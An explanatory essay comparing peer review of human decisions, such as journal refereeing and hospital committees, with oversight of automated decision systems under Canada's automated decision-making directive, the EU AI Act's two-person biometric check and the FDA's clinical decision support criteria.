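# Peer review of high-stakes AI decisions, and how it differs from review of human ones

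## What peer review is, and what changes when a machine decides

Peer review is the judgement of a decision, or of the person or system that makes it, by people who are competent in the same work but did not make the decision. Scientists review one another's papers before a journal publishes them, and doctors review one another's care after a patient has come to harm. Both practices need peers because an outsider usually cannot tell a bad decision from a good one that turned out badly.

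Software now makes or proposes decisions of similar weight when it reads scans, recommends that an insurer refuse a claim, or brakes a car. Whether these decisions should be reviewed in the same way depends partly on how well peer review works among people, and it works less well than its reputation suggests. It also depends on which parts of peer review still make sense when a machine makes the decision.

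### Referees and hospital committees

A journal editor or conference organiser sends a submitted paper to several researchers in the same field, who work unpaid and usually anonymously. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) lists three jobs for these referees: verifying that the evidence supports the claims, deciding whether the paper is good enough for the venue, and helping the authors improve it. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, almost every paper in 2021 had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply, the referees then discussed the paper, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommended acceptance or rejection. A mistaken rejection is annoying but seldom final, since the authors can submit the paper elsewhere.

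Hospital peer review is harsher, because the committee judges a colleague. Weiss and Richman (2022), in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, describe how it works in the United States. After a patient dies or is harmed, a committee of physicians from several specialties, supported by nurses, safety experts and lawyers, reviews what the responsible doctor did. The members compare it with what doctors in that community usually do and look for a gross departure. Sometimes they also carry out a root cause analysis to try to identify the specific factors that caused the outcome. The committee reports to the hospital's medical executive committee, which physicians also lead. The review may end with no finding, or the hospital may withdraw the doctor's privileges, meaning permission to treat patients there. US hospitals must have a peer review process to receive money from Medicare, the federal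 insurance programme for older people.

Nothing colleagues tell the committee can be used in a later malpractice suit. The theory is that doctors will admit mistakes only if the admission can't be used against them in court. But review by close colleagues is open to abuse. Many committee members are reluctant to judge friends, classmates and the colleagues who send them patients, and groups of doctors have used committees to drive out a competitor. According to Weiss and Richman, one doctor, Timothy Patrick, received $2.2 million in an antitrust suit over such a "sham" review, and physicians elsewhere then became wary of serving on committees.

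Congress responded in 1986 with a law that protects reviewers who act in good faith. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, reviewers are protected if they reasonably believe that their action serves the quality of care, make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts warrant the action. A hearing meets the standard if the doctor may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, nobody on the panel competes directly with the doctor for business, and the hospital gives its decision in writing, with reasons. If delay might put someone's health in imminent danger, the hospital may suspend the doctor first and hold the hearing afterwards. The law doesn't impose a general duty to hold hearings, but the reviewers' legal protection depends on meeting these standards. It does require a hospital to notify the state's medical board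 of any review action that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days.

### How far human reviewers agree

Two competent reviewers often disagree about the same case. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) measured this disagreement in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*. They gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had bad outcomes after leaving hospital. After standard training, each physician rated how far medical care, rather than the disease, had caused the outcome, using a six-point scale. A rating of four or more counted as an adverse event, meaning harm caused by medical care.

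One physician found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. All 30 physicians agreed on only seven cases, and in each they attributed the harm to the disease rather than the care. Neither years since graduation nor previous reviewing experience explained why some were stricter than others.

The usual summary of such data is kappa, which strips out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

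kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the study by Forster and colleagues, the median kappa over all pairs of physicians was 0.26.

Those physicians worked alone from summaries and judged whether care had caused the harm, which is a narrower question than whether a doctor was at fault. A sitting committee seems to do better on the narrow question. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), the review committee of a Dutch university hospital judged 50 of its own old cases again, without access to its earlier verdicts. In 82% of cases, the committee repeated its first answer on whether care had caused harm. Chance would have given 50%, so kappa was (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64. Kappa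 fell to 0.32 on whether anyone could have prevented the harm, a question much closer to blame. This figure is rough because it rests on fewer than 25 cases, but one would expect reviewers to agree less, even with themselves, as the question gets closer to fault.

Scientific peer review has been tested in the same way. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS that year, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, about 26%. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares two verdicts on each of 882 papers, from committees that did not know a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If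 both had accepted papers at random, at the same average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. This gives a kappa of about 0.35, close to the doctors' figure.

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Rejections were more consistent, and a paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. When the organisers asked chairs why the committees had disagreed on a paper, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. One weakness of the experiment is that some authors wrote fuller replies to the committee that already liked their paper, which may have made the verdicts differ more.

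Cortes and Lawrence reanalyzed the 2014 scores to find the source of the disagreement. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's view of the paper. After they removed leniency, the shared and individual parts had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27). So about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

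But they warn against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If errors are unavoidable, it may even be better for them to vary, so that no one type of paper is rejected every time. This matters a good deal for machines because they can be extremely consistent.

Peer review can do good even when it is noisy. Hill, Martelli and Kuo (2018), in *A case for revisiting peer review*, studied the California prison system, whose medical care was so poor that a federal court took it over. The age-adjusted rate of natural deaths fell from 138.7 per 100,000 prisoners a year in 1998–2006 to 106.4 in 2007–2009, after the prisons had begun to test their doctors' competence, review their care and replace the worst of them, but before the broader quality programmes started. Standards had been extraordinarily low,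 and the state's own expert conceded that the system used to hire any doctor with "a license, a pulse, and a pair of shoes". The study is also retrospective, and Hill had led some of the reforms. It is decent evidence that removing dangerous doctors saves lives, but weaker evidence that committees improve care in ordinary hospitals, where studies of peer review have produced mixed results, according to *Beyond Compliance*.

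### Three moments for review

Reviewers can step in before a system goes into use, before a particular decision takes effect, or once the decision has had its effect.

In a review before launch, testers examine a whole system before anyone uses it on real people. The human counterpart is a hospital's check of a doctor's qualifications before admitting the doctor to its staff. Testers can run the system on thousands of old cases with known answers, sort the errors by type of patient, and send the system back before it hurts anyone. They cannot find problems with situations missing from their test cases, such as a rare disease, an unfamiliar scanner, or a use that nobody planned. Their verdict also does not cover later versions unless someone repeats the review.

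Review before acceptance means examining a single decision before it takes effect, as a journal's referees do with a paper. The reviewer may have information that the system lacked, such as a symptom the patient mentioned that morning, and can stop a wrong decision in time. But a reviewer who sees cases one by one will probably not notice that the system errs on a particular kind of patient who turns up once a week. This review also takes time, so it is impractical when a pilot must avoid an imminent collision.

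Review can also become mere sign-off, in which a person formally approves a decision whether or not they have examined it, and the signature doesn't show which. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny or to miss what the machine has missed, makes this more likely. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be showing this bias, and so may a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

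In after-the-fact review, auditors, investigators or a court examine a decision once it has taken effect. The hospital committee mostly does this kind of review. Investigators can take months, collect evidence from several parties and look for a pattern across many cases, but they come too late for the patient in question. They also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and Weiss and Richman point out that very few of the potentially harmful actions in a large hospital reach the committee.

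Knowing the outcome distorts judgement as well. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate how preventable each of 480 deaths was. A single physician's rating had a reliability of 0.14, where 1 is perfect. The researchers add that because all the raters knew the patient had died, they may have been too ready to blame a lapse in care.

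The legal test of reasonableness is meant to guard against this kind of hindsight. Courts judge whether a person took the care owed in the circumstances, given what they could have known at the time. A doctor who gave the right drug on the evidence then available acted reasonably even if the patient died of an unforeseeable reaction. Engineers who assess automated vehicles use a comparable standard called the reference driver, a model of how an attentive human would have reacted in a given traffic conflict. Courts have only begun to settle how far reasonableness extends to machines and the companies behind them.

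### What is different about a machine

Some of a reviewer's work is easier when a machine made the decision, because an investigator can resubmit the same case immediately, as many times as needed. The investigator can also change one detail, such as the patient's sex or postcode, and see whether the answer changes, which no one can do with a doctor. Testing the consistency of human decisions takes more preparation. To find out how arbitrary their conference's decisions were, the NeurIPS chairs had to recruit extra reviewers to handle about 10% more work. Klein and colleagues had to pick cases that were years old so that the committee would not remember them.

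Reviewers can rerun the original decision only if somebody kept the version of the system that made it, along with its settings and inputs, because the maker may have since replaced that version. Even then, some systems involve chance and produce different outputs on different runs. A rerun also shows only what the system does, not whether it is right.

When a machine makes the decision, reviewers rely on logs instead of memory. Good peer review among doctors, as Weiss and Richman describe it, needs accurate recollection, honest self-examination and colleagues who trust one another, which is why the law keeps the proceedings confidential. Reviewers don't need to promise confidentiality to get information from a log, and Weiss and Richman argue that the case for secrecy weakens once quality review uses data that hospitals have to exchange with one another. Still, a log contains only what its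 designers chose to record, and the company that holds it may have the most to lose from its contents.

The reasons for a decision are harder to review when a machine made it. A committee can ask a doctor why she acted as she did, although her answer may be a rationalisation, since many medical errors come from habits of thought that are difficult to uncover. Some software gives only a score, without reasons. A language model will produce a fluent explanation on request, but it generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and there is no guarantee that it describes the computation behind the decision.

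It helps to ask for checkable reasoning, which is a more modest demand than a true account of how the machine works. Checkable reasoning means grounds, given with a decision, that let a competent reader test whether the decision is right. "Based on age, allergies and current medication" only lists inputs, so the reader cannot use it to test the decision. "The patient is allergic to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a penicillin" is checkable, because the reader can look at the chart and a pharmacology textbook. Those grounds support a refusal to prescribe amoxicillin even if the system reached the refusal some other way. They do not assure the reviewer that the system will decide the next patient's case correctly. Rerunning the system with altered inputs gives better evidence of that than an explanation does.

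The hospital committee's sanctions depend on the doctor caring about them. Doctors have reason to fear losing privileges and being reported to the state board, and that fear presumably does some good before any committee meets. A hospital can withdraw software or restrict it to simpler cases, but software has no career to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the people who build, buy and use it. Weiss and Richman expect product liability, the law of defective goods, to take over part of what malpractice law now covers.

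A single change can reach every copy of an AI system at once, which gives its reviewers a power that no committee has over doctors. Lessons from hospital review spread slowly by comparison, partly because the confidentiality that makes doctors candid also keeps the findings inside the hospital. A faulty update spreads as fast as a good one, so each change of any size needs its own review before launch.

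### The same error rate in a doctor and in a system

Volume may be the most awkward difference in practice. Weiss and Richman put a hospital committee's load at perhaps a few dozen adverse outcomes a month, while the software that checks medication orders processes thousands of entries a day. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 2 million decisions a year, they would need about 167,000 hours, a full working year for more than 80 people. An organisation that bought the system to save labour is unlikely to hire that many reviewers, so it will have people check a sample of the decisions or sign them without reading them.

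At an error rate of 1 in 100, a system that decides 2 million cases makes 20,000 errors, and so do 1,000 doctors who decide 2,000 cases and make 20 errors each. The total alone is therefore no argument against the system, but the errors can be distributed differently. Doctors' mistakes are at least partly scattered, because one doctor catches what another misses, and a patient who asks for a second opinion has some chance of a different answer. The system's 20,000 errors could all fall on one kind of patient. If such patients make up 2% of the caseload, or 40,000 people, the system misjudges half of them, and a second opinion from another copy of the same software will probably repeat the mistake.

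Random sampling can miss this. An auditor who draws 500 decisions will find about five errors among the doctors' cases and about five among the system's, and may well pass both. The auditor has to sort the sample by kind of patient to see that all five of the system's errors were among the ten or so patients in the affected group.

Once somebody has found the fault, though, one correction to the machine may prevent all future errors of that kind, whereas a health service would have to find and retrain its doctors one at a time. Somebody still has to trace the patients affected by earlier errors, which good logs make possible, and engineers have to run old cases through the new version to check that the correction has not broken something else.

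### Whether a machine has peers

Peer review assumes that the reviewers could have done the work themselves. Weiss and Richman doubt that this holds for medical AI. Physicians do not understand the algorithms, and computer scientists and software engineers are more likely to have the skills to examine them. If the system draws on unpublished patterns, the committee will lack information that the system used to direct the treatment. Weiss and Richman liken AI to an uncooperative physician who speaks another language, and conclude that human oversight of it will be "by definition, deficient".

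Reviewers can often check a decision they could not have made themselves. A doctor who would not have spotted a tumour can still read the biopsy report. Review is harder when no later result shows whether the decision was right. If a system advises against a treatment and the patient goes without it, nobody learns what the treatment would have done, so a reviewer who cannot follow the system's reasoning has no other basis for judging the advice.

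A second machine could keep up with the first, and may be the only reviewer that can. But a copy shares every fault of the original, and a rival product trained on similar records may share many of them. Cortes and Lawrence saw some value in human referees making different errors. Machines with the same faults would lack that variety, so the second could miss the errors it is supposed to catch.

Weiss and Richman forecast that AI may end peer review in medicine altogether, but their practical suggestions are more hopeful. A hospital could require a physician to sign off on every diagnosis or treatment the software proposes. It could watch a new system closely for a trial period, as accredited hospitals already do with new members of the medical staff. After a serious error, it could bring in programmers, much as it now asks a biomedical engineer to determine whether an infusion pump or its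 operator failed. Programmers can establish whether the software did what its makers intended, but doctors are still needed to judge whether that was good medicine. A panel competent to judge the decision would therefore probably need both.

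## Canada's rule that government decision systems be peer reviewed before launch

Canada's federal government requires experts to review many of its automated decision systems before using them on the public, and calls this peer review. The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that supervises federal administration. The directive covers decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit. It also covers software that only scores applicants for a human officer.

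Early versions of the directive didn't require departments to publish anything about their peer reviews, and didn't make clear when a review had to be finished. The Government of Canada listed both gaps in a presentation for its third review of the directive. The 2023 version closed them by requiring departments to publish each review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the aim was to improve transparency, testing and monitoring, and to make senior officials more accountable.

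### How a department scores its own system

The department that wants the system first fills in a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department has taken to control it. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of these, and questions about the effects on people, including how long they last and whether the department can reverse them, account for 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

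The mitigation questions carry 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, deducts 15% from its risk score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

Suppose a system collects 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level 3. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls by 15% to 76.5 points, which is 45% of the maximum and puts it at Level 2. Under the 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Level 3 but not at Level 2.

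| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Final decision (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone |
| 2 (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert, one report | The system may decide alone |
| 3 (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert, one report | A human decides |
| 4 (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts, two independent reports | A human decides |

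Level 4 is hard to reach. A department that qualifies for the deduction gets there only if its system scores about 89% of all the risk points. The level combines many risks, so it doesn't measure how badly one decision can hurt someone. A system with the maximum score for effects on people and type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%, and would be at Level 2. This case is artificial, since a system with drastic effects on people will nearly always use sensitive data as well.

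The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, since a department that hasn't found out whether its software keeps learning in use may get a lower risk score than one that knows it does.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the answers still fit the system they built. They publish the second version on the government's open data website. They must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

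Peer reviewers are supposed to catch a wrong score, but Level 1 systems have no peer reviewers. If a department wrongly scores its system at Level 1, the people most likely to notice the error never review it. Only the Secretariat, which oversees compliance, or an outsider who reads the published assessment could then catch it.

### Who the reviewers are

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department finds and selects its own reviewers. They may come from a government body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private firm. The department can also use an advisory board named by the Secretariat. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. Together, they should cover technical fields, such as statistics and machine learning, and ethical ones,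 such as privacy and public policy.

The guide's examples of relevant experience are studying the social effects of programmes, analysing data, and building or evaluating systems. They don't include deciding claims by hand, so these reviewers are not quite peers in the hospital sense. A department should probably add an experienced benefits officer to the panel, because an officer may know, as a statistician may not, which documents honest applicants tend to lack. The guide does recommend consulting people from the groups the system will affect.

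Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including earlier work on the system, personal or institutional ties to the department, and payment for the review. The department then decides whether it has dealt with the conflict adequately. The guide advises departments to choose outsiders and to be wary of reviewing each other's systems. It permits payment if the amount is fair and documented. The US law on hospital review keeps a doctor's direct competitors off the panel because they may be too hostile. In Canada, a reviewer is more likely to be too friendly, because the department picks the reviewer and may want to hire the same person again.

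### What they examine and what happens to the report

Reviewers first check the questionnaire answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If the assessment needs correcting, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, because the level determines which other requirements apply. They then look at data quality, possible bias, privacy, security, the choice of model, and the department's plans for managing risk. They also check whether staff are ready to use the system and whether people can challenge its decisions. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

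The department should supply test results, audit trails, source code and the reasons for its design choices. But reviewers get access to the model only "where possible", and they don't have to reproduce the department's results. A review can therefore rest largely on the department's own paperwork. Journal referees often rely on documents too, but they usually have little choice. Reviewers who only read the department's documents miss the chance to rerun the system on altered cases.

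The final report lists the reviewers and the model version, separates major problems from minor ones, and recommends changes. At Levels 2 and 3, several reviewers may contribute, but they combine their findings into one report. Level 4 requires at least two independent reports. This matters because reviewers can disagree, as the paired NeurIPS committees often did. A minister would want to know if two experts disagreed about a benefits system, and a merged report could easily hide that.

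Reviewers can't block a launch. The department responds in writing, committing to changes or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme considers the report and the response before launch. The department therefore chooses the reviewers and also decides how to act on their advice, whereas at a journal the editor, not the author, usually does both. Under the 2023 text, a Level 3 system also needs approval from the department's head, and a Level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board, so only Level 4 systems need approval from outside the department.

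The department must publish the review in English and French before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent this, it may publish a plain-language summary instead, but it must justify doing so. The Government of Canada only encourages departments to publish their responses to the review, so readers may learn what the experts criticised without learning what the department did about it.

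The 2023 text also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using the panel. This was a weak substitute, because a journal's referees were unlikely to check whether a particular benefits office was ready to use the software. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the 2025 amendments, dropped this option.

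The peer review covers less of what happens after launch, when software continues to change. The guide ties the review to the first release, even for projects that keep developing the software in short cycles. A significant modification requires a new impact assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and that assessment shows whether further requirements apply. But smaller changes can add up, and the published findings may describe a version that the department no longer uses. The 2023 text requires departments to keep every released version of proprietary components, so an investigator can examine the version used in a disputed decision.

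The government enforces the directive itself. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's summary, people consulted during the third review asked for stronger oversight, a public register of systems and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. The government now has an AI register, listed among the services in its *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* points to the lack of independent enforcement, and adds that the directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of such software. Button sells departments help with these rules, so it isn't a neutral source, but if it is right about the tax agency, the directive has a large gap.

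### A sound system can still get one applicant wrong

A system might recommend whether to pay a benefit to people who are too ill to work. Reviewers might find that its training data contain few applicants from remote communities. They might object that it treats a missed hospital appointment as a sign of recovery, when the person may have been too sick to travel. Or they might notice that the department tested only overall accuracy, without comparing groups. Any of these faults could affect thousands of people if it were not fixed before launch.

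The same reviewers can't help an applicant whose hospital later puts another patient's letter in her file, because her application didn't exist when they reviewed the system. If the system got 20 of 1,000 old cases wrong, they can expect roughly 20 errors in the next 1,000 similar cases, but they can't say which cases those will be. An officer who opens her file may see the wrong name on the letter immediately, but is badly placed to spot a pattern across files.

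The directive therefore has separate rules for individual decisions. At Levels 3 and 4, the 2023 text requires humans to intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. That wording would allow staff to simply sign off on the system's output. The 2024 proposal required staff at these levels to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, with the power to override them. At Levels 1 and 2, it let the system decide alone but gave staff a role in quality control and the same power to override. The version adopted in 2025 numbers its clauses differently from the proposal, so the wording may also have changed.

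The proposal also required departments to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and to use these records to correct the system. An officer's correction of one file would then become evidence about the software, which would connect the two kinds of review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in a checklist on human intervention. It argues that a system that needs frequent human correction has a faulty design and should stay out of use until its makers fix it (EDPS, 2026).

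A high override rate is a bad sign, but a low one is hard to interpret. Officers who override 1 recommendation in 200 may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading the files. A department could find out which by having other officers decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's recommendations.

Explanations give applicants a chance to find errors in decisions themselves. Under the 2024 proposal, every department would publish a general account of how its system works. For systems rated Level 2 or higher, anyone refused a benefit or service would also get the main factors behind the decision, in plain language, and a description of how officers used the system's output. An applicant can check the reasoning only if the explanation includes details such as "Our records show 540 hours of work and the programme requires 600", which she can compare with her payslips.

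Someone who disputes a decision needs somewhere to take the complaint. The directive's 2023 text requires departments to provide whatever means of challenge already exist, and the proposal added that these should be timely, effective and easy to use. The directive doesn't create a new right of appeal. Recourse also depends on someone having a reason to complain. People appeal when a department wrongly refuses them money, but few will report that it has wrongly paid them, so the department's own monitoring has to find those errors.

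### Two people for every match

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has a stricter rule for individual decisions than anything in the Canadian directive. Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification, in which software compares a face or another bodily feature with a database to identify someone. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover software that only checks whether a person is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

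Canada's Level 4 experts examine a system once, whereas the EU's two checkers must examine every match that somebody wants to act on. The EU checkers protect people from false matches, such as when the software mistakes an innocent traveller for a suspect, but they do nothing about matches the software misses, because there is no match to confirm.

How much a second checker adds depends on how independent the two checks are. If each checker would wrongly confirm 1 false match in 10 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm only about 1 in 100. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 1 in 10. Breast screening, where two radiologists may read the same scan, relies on the same logic. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't forbid the second checker to know the first one's answer. Its preamble allows one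 of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that a log of both checks could be enough, though a log can't prove that both people compared the faces.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, and a false match can harm a person most when they act on it, so much of the rule's value will depend on how many governments use this wide exception.

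## The US rule that doctors must be able to check a recommendation's basis

In the United States, regulation of medical software can depend on whether doctors can check the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, as it does pacemakers and scanners. In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products the agency considers exempt. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

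### The four criteria

The exemption is in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which the government publishes on its govinfo site. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from a monitor such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
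3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion excludes much software from the exemption. The FDA (2026) treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that analyses a mammogram is a device however well it explains its findings, while software that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption either.

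The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to do. The maker must therefore give the doctor the means to check a recommendation before accepting it, but the wording does not require the doctor to check. The software can still be exempt even if a doctor approves every suggestion without reading it.

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it is regulated, and its maker may first need clearance or approval from the FDA. Many AI products have obtained it. In effect, the exemption replaces the FDA's examination before launch with a doctor's ability to check each recommendation. The FDA's examination also has gaps. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had approved, of which only 62 (9.0%) had a prospective study for monitoring the device after its release.

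The Secretary of Health and Human Services can withdraw the exemption and bring software back under the device rules after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment. Under the statute on govinfo, the Secretary must again consider, among other factors, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.

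### What the doctor should be able to see

The guidance isn't binding, and makers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends fairly specific disclosures. The maker should state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and which patients it covers. It should also list the data the software needs, explain how to obtain them and specify how good they must be. A plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm should let doctors judge whether the data used resemble their own patients, and tell them for which groups the software is untested or performs inconsistently. Each recommendation should come with the relevant facts about the patient, including a warning if expected data are missing or corrupted.

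Much of this isn't reasoning that a doctor can check. A description of the training data helps her decide how far to trust the software in general, but she can't use it to test a recommendation for a particular patient. The facts about the patient are more useful for that, particularly if the software also shows how it applied its logic to them. The FDA gives the example of matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

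Two of the FDA's examples show that what software discloses can determine whether it is treated as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. Both support non-urgent decisions and tell the doctor which patient details they used. The cancer software is exempt because it also identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points to those that best match the patient. The depression software does not provide this information, so the FDA treats it as a device.

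A third example, closer to modern machine learning, is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and it is not meant for urgent use. It still fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor can't tell which information the software took from the record, whether the developers kept their test cases separate from their training cases, or which variables drove the recommendation.

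### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

The previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The law firm Covington explains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA had put a lot of weight on the statute's use of the plural "recommendations". Developers seemed to need a list of options even where only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

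The 2022 text also said that software giving a patient's risk of a specific disease was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA has deleted this statement and now lists several risk scores as examples of software it will not act against. But they point out that the agency has not changed its reading of the law. Under that reading, such products still fail the third criterion, and the FDA could reconsider its decision not to act against them.

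The FDA also relaxed its disclosure advice. A developer can now summarise its general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, put the most important information first and avoid overloading the doctor. This is sensible up to a point, since doctors are unlikely to read long documentation to check a recommendation. It also helps companies that want to keep their algorithms secret, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe. They wonder whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they find it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

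FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington sees no fundamental shift, and the examples below mostly support that view. Small changes to a product still affect whether the FDA regulates it.

| Software the FDA leaves alone | Similar software it regulates | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same events within the next 24 hours | Urgency |
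| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment | Urgency |
| Proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences | Also analyses brain scans | Image analysis |
| Ranks cancer drugs and identifies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | Disclosure |

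The FDA promoted the revision as an AI measure, but it barely covers AI. It lists AI and machine learning among the methods that a developer might describe to doctors, but doesn't explain how a product built on them could meet the criteria. Covington points to medical chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals as cases the agency has left open.

### Why urgent decisions fail the test

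The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, because a doctor in a hurry has less chance to consider anything other than the software's suggestion.

In 2022 the FDA placed this limit on urgent software under the third criterion, where critics said the statute did not support it. In January 2026 it moved the limit to the fourth, which fits better because the statute requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. National Law Review reported that the 6 January text still tied urgency to the third criterion in at least one place, and a correction on 29 January deleted one such reference. Urgent software was a device before the revision and still is, so little changed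 in practice.

The FDA has not said how soon a predicted event must be to count as too urgent. It considers a prediction for the next 24 hours too urgent, but it will tolerate an estimate of the chance of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. A developer whose software predicts a week ahead has to guess how the agency would treat it.

### A dose and a sepsis score

Suppose an 80-year-old woman needs a drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. The drug's label gives a normal dose of 500 mg twice a day, reduced to 250 mg for patients whose kidneys clear less than 30 ml of blood a minute. The software recommends 250 mg, quotes the label and shows its calculation:

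clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

= 0.85 × 60 × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 28 ml a minute

This is the Cockcroft–Gault formula for women, a standard estimate of kidney function. Weight is in kilograms, and creatinine, a waste product measured in blood, is in milligrams per decilitre. The doctor can look up the label, repeat the calculation and compare the inputs with the patient without knowing how the software works. If the doctor finds that the 60 kg came from an old record and the woman now weighs 72 kg, the estimate rises to 34 ml a minute and the normal dose applies.

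Software like this should pass the fourth criterion if the decision isn't urgent. Because it recommends one dose, it would also depend on the FDA's new tolerance for single recommendations. The FDA gives a similar example of software that passes, which lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, names the guidelines it used, and shows how the patient's details match them and which expected details are missing.

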